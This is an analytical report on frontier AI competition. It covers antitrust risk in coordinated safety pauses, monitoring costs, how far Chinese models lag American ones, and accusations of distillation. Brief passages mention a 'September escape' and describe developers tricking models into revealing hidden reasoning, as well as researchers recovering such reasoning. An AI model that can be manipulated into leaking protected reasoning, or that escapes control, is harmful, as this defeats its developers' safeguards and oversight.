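The plaintiffs rely on public statements rather than leaked documents, claiming the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, and the next day Lehane confirmed the talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

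Lawyers distinguish between testing models together and agreeing to slow down because the two affect customers differently. Companies that share tests, report incidents to one another or agree on how to measure danger still compete to build the best product, and American courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are limiting competition. When competitors agree to restrict output, courts often condemn the agreement without closely weighing its benefits and harms.

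A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making a similar argument, and their best defense would be a law that requires the slowdown.

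Common thresholds like OpenAI's would lie somewhere between a shared standard and an agreement on pace. Companies that agree on how to measure a dangerous capability are setting a standard, but if they also promise not to pass the threshold until all of them are ready, they are agreeing on pace.

The plaintiffs would have to prove that there was an agreement and that it harmed them. The events of the autumn do not help them much, because OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, the September escape happened two days after they filed their complaint, and the companies kept releasing models. A company may also lawfully slow down in response to a competitor's slowdown if the two have not agreed to do so. But if it says publicly that it is responding to the competitor, future plaintiffs could quote the statement as evidence. The suit therefore gives companies a reason to describe every pause as their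 own decision, which makes it harder for outsiders to recognise when one company is in fact matching another.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It gave a number only for monitoring, which it estimated to need extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (running of models) that it monitors.

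That 20% could delay OpenAI longer than the pauses did. On a fixed number of chips, a workload consisting entirely of monitored inference would take 72 days instead of 60. That 12-day delay would be longer than the September pause, which lasted at most 11 days. Real training runs include work that needs no such monitoring, so the delay would be shorter, but it would recur with every run. Competitors that monitor their models less would gain a little from OpenAI's caution every day, but they wouldn't learn of it from an announcement.

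Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race, and Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became headline news, according to techtrenches.dev, but they had been trading for only 11 days, and an index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy. The rise is therefore little evidence of how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Any loss would come later in 2027, if a competitor's model arrived while Anthropic's was still in training.

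### Do the calls serve the companies?

Critics of Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals most often charge that they would protect the companies that made them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, called Amodei's second essay "Skynet with a press office", Freedom Bunker reports. He argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shape them and shut out newcomers. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body meant to regulate it. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI in line but offers nothing to restrain the officials who could shut it down.

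techtrenches.dev makes a different charge, that Anthropic gets the credit for a sacrifice it may not be making. The company's products arrived on schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start the postponed run. In the blog's view the announcement served as a safety warning to investors before the listing and as safety leadership to the public after it.

Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, and answers that it has "tried to prioritize caution over speed". Anthropic's record of holding back Mythos partly supports this, but his proposals are stronger evidence against the accusation. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would probably ask for a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei instead says, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that federal rules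 should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with them should not protect a company from liability for harm.

The wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to companies whose models advance the frontier, not to start-ups that only build products on other people's models. Le Pogam's worry is more serious for a challenger that does reach the frontier. Audits, evaluators and security teams cost about the same whatever a company's income, and a newcomer would have to pay for them just as it began to compete. The tighter chip export controls that Amodei supports would also hold back foreign rivals. His company could benefit from these measures even if his motives are sincere.

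Whether competitors join a proposal depends partly on whether they think it is self-serving. Musk, whose company would have to accept the same limits, said Amodei was right, but he gave up nothing by saying so. Chinese state media took the September essay as an attempt to hold China back. A rule that outsiders enforce could test both Musk's support and the state media's suspicion, but thezvi, who supports most of Amodei's principles, doubts that the weaker parts would do so. He does not know how to write a requirement for risk reports that xAI, Meta or Anthropic could not game if it chose to.

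## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese developers?

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because Chinese developers would pull ahead if they slowed by more. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Researchers also disagree about how large the lead is now. Estimates published in 2026 range from a 3% difference on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to about eight months.

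### How to measure a lag in months

Researchers measure a lag by comparing the dates when the leader and the follower first reached the same score on a common scale. The research group Epoch AI maintains one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-5 scores 150, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

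On 17 December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scores 142.83. DeepSeek's updated R1, released on 28 May 2025, scores 142.19. If a score within one point counts as a match, the lag at this level was 162 days, or 5.3 months. If the follower has to score higher, the lag to Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model, released on 25 July 2025 with a score of 145.81, was 220 days, or 7.2 months.

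The averages depend just as much on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI counted scores within one point as equal when it compared the two countries, and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI used a looser rule to compare open and closed models between January and late May 2026. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. By that rule, open models were four months behind on average. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the average is six months.

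The average gap in that period was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to advance by 8 points. The same set of test results therefore supports lag estimates of four, six or seven months.

The lag also grows between Chinese releases. If the best Chinese model is four months behind when it comes out, and no Chinese developer releases a better one, the lag is seven months three months later. Epoch AI accounts for this by measuring the gap every day and averaging. Most other estimates measure it when a Chinese model is released, which is when the gap is smallest.

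### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. It scored 133.1, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading American model from June 2024, but lower than OpenAI's o1-mini from September. V3 was therefore about six months behind by Epoch AI's method. It scored almost ten points below o1, which had been released nine days earlier.

V3 became famous for its low training cost. DeepSeek's technical report put it at $5.576 million, or 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in the report that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the purchase of chips. Many commentators still took it for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion.

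The $5.6 million is better compared with the cost of one American training run than with the billions that American companies were spending, which also paid for research, data centres and serving customers. Amodei wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was roughly what he would expect from the normal fall in costs. He had an interest in playing V3 down, but the efficiency gain was real. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about a sixth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and V3 scores 7 points higher than GPT-4.

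DeepSeek released R1, its first major reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.3, above o1-mini but about 3.5 points below o1, which puts it about four months behind the American frontier. No Chinese model came closer between 2023 and 2025. DeepSeek described R1 as comparable to o1, which was then 34 days old, and many people concluded that China had caught up. But OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 appeared, and the version it released in April scores 147.3.

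Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, summarises a newsletter from that month as showing that R1 rivalled o1 "at 30x lower cost". This figure roughly matches the difference in the prices the two companies charged users, so it doesn't show the difference in what they spent on development.

### From V4 to Kimi K3.1

The table compares Chinese models on Epoch AI's index with the highest-scoring American model available on the day each was released. The last column converts the gap into time, at 14 points a year. R1's score comes from the December 2025 edition of the index and the others from the May 2026 edition.

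| Chinese model | Released | Score | Best American model | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | o1, 142.8 | 9.7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, 142.8 | 3.5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
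| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 | 5 |

R1 came unusually close to the American frontier. The gap has widened since then, but it is still narrower than it was after V3, which came out less than a month before R1. The gap also grew to nearly 8 points within three days of Kimi K2.6's release, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government office that tests AI models. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI also noted that a growing number of companies were working at China's frontier.

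DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks it had chosen before seeing any results, and found the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks the models solve. In its method, a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

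In June Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model at the time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes K3 as by far the largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 also came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, another composite of many benchmarks. The debate about whether China had caught up then began again.

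A week later the American and British governments published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability. In one test, K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models finished it in six and seven. When asked to write working exploits for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so for about 20. The evaluators called the results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on the Chrome benchmark.

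Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 by August. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. This can be true even if the lag is constant, because a follower that stays six months behind will still become good enough to win customers at some point. The leader then has more to lose by slowing down.

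In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3's cyber scores matched those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. It also reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each, so a model half a year behind can still do serious damage.

In September Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6 and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, one of its smaller models. SiliconANGLE reported Xiaomi's claim that MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index that month with 58.

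V4.1 Flash received more attention because of a different benchmark. It scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence concluded that the American lead had shrunk to 3%, a record low, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But VentureBeat reported that the model scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index, a third below Opus 5.5. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

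The strongest Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index late in 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47 points. Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Why the estimates disagree

Several groups tested GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release, and the lag they found depended heavily on the test. Four of the results in the table come from government testers. Two are from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and two are from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

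| Test of GLM-5.2 | American model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's own claim, for coding | Between Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
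| Long simulated attacks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |

**Public and unseen tests.** Developers can tune a model to perform well on benchmarks that anyone can download. Zhipu based its claim on standard coding benchmarks, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on three public mathematics competitions, scoring 96% or 97% while GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. But it was far behind on PortBench, with 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%, and on a reasoning test with mostly private questions, with 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%.

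According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open models can look strong yet handle unfamiliar tasks less well (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). He works for a competitor, but CAISI's results support his view.

Exposure to the questions cannot be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring 32% against 71%. Those challenges are hard, whereas the mathematics problems are now too easy to separate the leading models.

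**Single scores and percentages.** Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, and the top models had ratings of around 1,500. A 2.7% lead is therefore about 40 points, which means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage has little meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 1.6% without changing a single vote.

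Votes also measure what people like in everyday answers, and a model can please voters without being able to complete a long programming task. An index that combines many tests is less easily skewed by a single strength, but its results still depend on the choice of tests.

**Open and Chinese models.** Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag and UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months are for open models from any country. In 2026 the distinction between open and Chinese models hardly matters, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. It mattered more when Meta's Llama models were among the best open ones. A Chinese company could also keep a stronger model closed, but Epoch AI's scores show little sign of this. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored slightly lower than the open Qwen3 model Alibaba had released in July.

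**Released and unreleased models.** Most estimates compare released models, and American companies sometimes hold their best models back. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos in early 2026, the best released models were behind the best that existed. In CAISI's later tests, an early version of Mythos scored 57% at developing exploits, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. When an American company delays a release, the measured lag can therefore shrink even if no Chinese company has sped up. Observers could easily mistake that for a rival exploiting a slowdown. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those.

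Some testing errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. Testers who rent an open model from another company may get a poorly configured copy, as the LessWrong post points out. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproducing some of Zhipu's published results. UK AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. CAISI also has a political mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its first report on DeepSeek was part of its response to that directive. But its method is public, and its estimate that GLM-5.2 is six months behind is close to the lag that Epoch AI's stricter rule gives for open models.

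These lags don't account for cost. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. A customer who needs only last year's level of ability may therefore prefer the Chinese model.

### Has the gap narrowed since January 2025?

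| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, in points | 3.5 (R1, January 2025) | 8 (average, January to May 2026) | Wider |
| Epoch AI's index, in months | 4 (R1, January 2025) | 4 to 6 (average, January to May 2026) | Same or wider |
| Cyber tests by UK AISI | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) | Narrower |
| Overall ability, by CAISI | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) | Slightly narrower |
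| Arena votes, by Stanford | 1.7% (February 2025) | 2.7% (March 2026) | Slightly wider |
| LiveBench, in The Business Times | 15% (early 2026) | 3% (September 2026) | Narrower |
| Artificial Analysis index, in points | 9 (June 2026) | 18 (late 2026) | Wider |

The gap seems to have stayed roughly the same. On broad tests of ability, Chinese models were four months behind when R1 came out, which was when the gap was narrowest, and about four to eight months behind in the first half of 2026. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is towards the high end. Both sides improved a great deal. Kimi K2.6 scored 12 points higher than R1 had 15 months earlier, and the American frontier rose by about as much or slightly more.

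The measures that moved most are the least reliable. LiveBench is a single benchmark, and the fall to 3% depends on one model that did much worse elsewhere. Artificial Analysis changed its method during the second half of 2026 to include tests on which Chinese models do worse, which explains part of the increase from 9 points to 18. The rest probably reflects a real American advance, since Claude Fable 5.2 and other new models came out in the same months.

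The narrowing that UK AISI found is better evidence, because the institute ran its own tests in both years. But it covers only cyber skills and two recent models, and UK AISI warned that it could not say whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 had not done so by July. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, at the upper end of UK AISI's range. That could mean that the gap had started to grow again, or only that the two groups use different tests.

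None of these methods can detect a change of one or two months. Epoch AI recalculates past scores whenever it adds results, and its score for GPT-5.2 rose by 1.7 points between two editions. That rise equals about six weeks of progress at the frontier, which is also the length of Anthropic's delay.

The newest evidence suggests a wider gap. Tom's Hardware says the lag could reach nine months, compared with the three to six that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated in September. It cites tighter limits on renting chips abroad, stronger defences against distillation, and a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips. Nine months is a projection, though, and one strong Chinese release could suddenly shorten the measured lag, as R1 did in January 2025.

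## How do distillation and open weights pass the leader's progress to followers?

A follower that trains on a stronger model's answers skips much of the trial and error that the leader went through. The more it depends on those answers, the more a slowdown by the leader will slow it too, whether or not it wants to. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of training on American models' answers without permission and on a huge scale. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to the Chinese developers' progress.

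### From teacher to student

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the classical form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A "student" model learns to give each possible next word the same probability as a stronger "teacher" does. Suppose that only three words can follow "The cat sat on the":

| | mat | sofa | roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (*p*) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
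| Student before training (*q*) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Student after one step | 0.574 | 0.224 | 0.202 |

The student's loss, the number that training reduces, is the sum over all words of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), which is zero when the two models agree. Here it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.099. The student computes its probabilities from a score for each word, and training changes each score in proportion to *p* − *q*. The score for "mat" rises by 0.20, while those for "sofa" and "roof" fall by 0.05 and 0.15. After one such step the loss is 0.046.

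The student also learns from the teacher's small probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors trained a student to read handwritten digits without showing it any 3s. After they adjusted one setting, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test, because the teacher had given a higher probability of being a 3 to images of other digits that looked a little like a 3.

A customer who buys access to a closed model usually sees only the text it produces. When the teacher writes "mat", training raises the student's probability for "mat" and lowers its probabilities for "sofa" and "roof" equally, although the teacher gives "sofa" twice the probability of "roof". Over many answers these errors cancel out, because the teacher writes "mat" seven times in ten, "sofa" twice and "roof" once. But the student needs about 100 answers to learn the figure for "sofa" to within four percentage points. Developers make up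 for this by collecting many answers. With open weights they don't need to, since anyone who downloads the model can read its probabilities directly.

A model's reasoning is especially useful for distillation because the student model can imitate a worked solution step by step, while a bare answer to a hard problem reveals little about how to solve the next one. American companies therefore hide most of their models' reasoning or show only a summary.

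The teacher can also help train the student without having its answers copied. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists three other uses: inventing practice tasks, removing errors from training data, and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters more as tasks get longer, because judging a rewritten computer program takes a much more capable model than checking a sum.

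### What distillation transfers well and badly

In its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made by Alibaba. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning alone and the other on about 800,000 worked examples prepared with R1. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, the reinforcement-learning copy scored 47% and the distilled copy 72.6%. R1, a far larger model, scored 79.8%.

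Distillation can work with far fewer examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a similar Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, partly because they also made it reason for longer before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model improved only from 49% to 59.6%, well short of o1-preview's 73.3%.

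A thousand examples can teach a model to use what it learned in pre-training, but they can't supply much knowledge that it lacks. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) had similarly found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style and were liked by human raters, but did not improve at most tasks that the examples had not covered. Distillation therefore works best for a follower that already has a strong pre-trained model, as the leading Chinese developers do.

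These experiments used small models and public tests, and no one has published a comparable one at the frontier. According to CNAS, such an experiment would require training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need data that outsiders do not have. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in-house research in which distillation significantly improved coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than Chinese developers had collected, but it gives no scores.

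In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro did much better on public mathematics competitions than on a private programming test. Distillation could produce this pattern by passing on familiar kinds of problem-solving better than general ability. But a developer short of chips might also choose to concentrate on mathematics and coding, and CNAS concludes that outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart.

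### The accusations

OpenAI began complaining about distillation by Chinese developers in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September report named seven developers.

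| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
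| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total, though the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detection. The counts also don't measure training examples, since Anthropic says most of Zhipu's exchanges went into cleaning reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems. In that last case, the leader's product would have sped up a follower's research as it does the leader's own.

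Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. According to the company, the developers got access through resellers and networks of false accounts, bought recorded conversations from third parties, and tricked the models into revealing hidden reasoning.

The US government joined in the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote in a memo that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The copies lacked the originals' full capabilities, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported, but Kratsios thought they could seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. The Next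 Web noted that the memo was a policy statement and announced no sanctions. A House committee had unanimously approved a bill that would authorise them the day before.

In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. The administration supports open-weight models, so Kratsios distinguished "legitimate AI distillation" from large-scale covert copying (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). The National Security Agency issued an advisory on 8 September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the American agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

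OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning, beginning in the first week of July. OpenAI linked a core part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, but was not sure that a single group was responsible. Its figures are much smaller than Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports about 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, not all of them successful. Those requests cannot have contributed to Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July.

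In October The Information reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra (The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*). OpenAI had begun rolling out Astra on 3 September, and DeepSeek launched its upgrade 44 days later, on 17 October. The report relied on anonymous sources, and no one has published logs or training data that would confirm it (International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). If the report is true, distillation still did not let Moonshot catch up, since Kimi K3.1 Pro remained well behind the best American model.

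### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and information from other companies. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

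Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and its February post argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it already supported. But the allegations are specific enough for the accused to rebut in detail. Independent researchers have shown that one part of the story is technically possible by recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in July. The attacks stopped working after the researchers alerted the companies. Their work doesn't show who else had done it.

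DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It wrote that the web pages used to pre-train V3, the model R1 was built on, included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not included such text on purpose, and told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be certain, but that other groups' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without copying. The paper is about R1, so it does not address Anthropic's allegations about 2026.

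In July, Moonshot denied making Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. Researchers quoted by the South China Morning Post said evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

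Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times after Anthropic accused it of distillation in June. But Tian Feng, a former head of research at SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three months later Anthropic named SenseTime as well. A commentary from Fudan University attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

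Some Chinese researchers accept part of the charge. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, also of Fudan, as saying that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS adds that if distillation were not worthwhile, these companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error". That is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is, because a company short of chips would use any source of good data that needed little compute, even one that saved it only a few weeks.

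### How much did it contribute?

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked solutions. CNAS cites both estimates and concludes that if the three companies had divided the total equally, each would have collected more than 6.4 billion tokens "by orders of magnitude."

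An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set, so one order of magnitude at most, and the shares were far from equal. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate of roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it would have collected 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set, while MiniMax would have collected at least 120 billion. On the February figures, distillation from Claude could have mattered a great deal to MiniMax but probably mattered little to DeepSeek. The September figures for DeepSeek are about 80 times larger, which at the same rate would be more than 110 billion tokens in two weeks. Models that DeepSeek released before that July could not have used those tokens.

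The number of exchanges sets only an upper limit on how much followers benefit. The exchanges include failed attempts, duplicates and ordinary customers' conversations, and the s1 experiment suggests that thousands of well-chosen examples can be more useful than millions of random ones.

Distillation also saves the follower chips, because the American company's computers generate the training data. The follower still has to pre-train a model good enough to learn from that data, which is why Anthropic argues that restricting chips also limits distillation.

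### Weights, papers, people and proof

Followers also learn from leaders in ways that need no access to a paid model and, in most cases, break no rules.

A developer can build on weights that others have published. Meta released Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model, on 6 December 2024. DeepSeek trained a copy of it on R1's solutions and released that copy with R1 on 20 January 2025, 45 days later. Open weights can also help American developers catch up with Chinese ones, and Muennighoff's American team started from a Chinese model. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model and published the result, the others can distil that copy freely. A leader may therefore gain little by stopping six of seven followers from distilling its models.

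Published methods take somewhat longer to spread because a developer has to check that they work at scale. In December 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan described Muon, a more efficient way of updating a model during training. Eleven weeks later Moonshot published a test of Muon on a model with 16 billion parameters, and in July 2025 it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of the method.

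People who change employers take with them the lessons of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, and they had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022. Moves to China are harder to assess. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025, but outsiders cannot separate his contribution to its later models from everyone else's.

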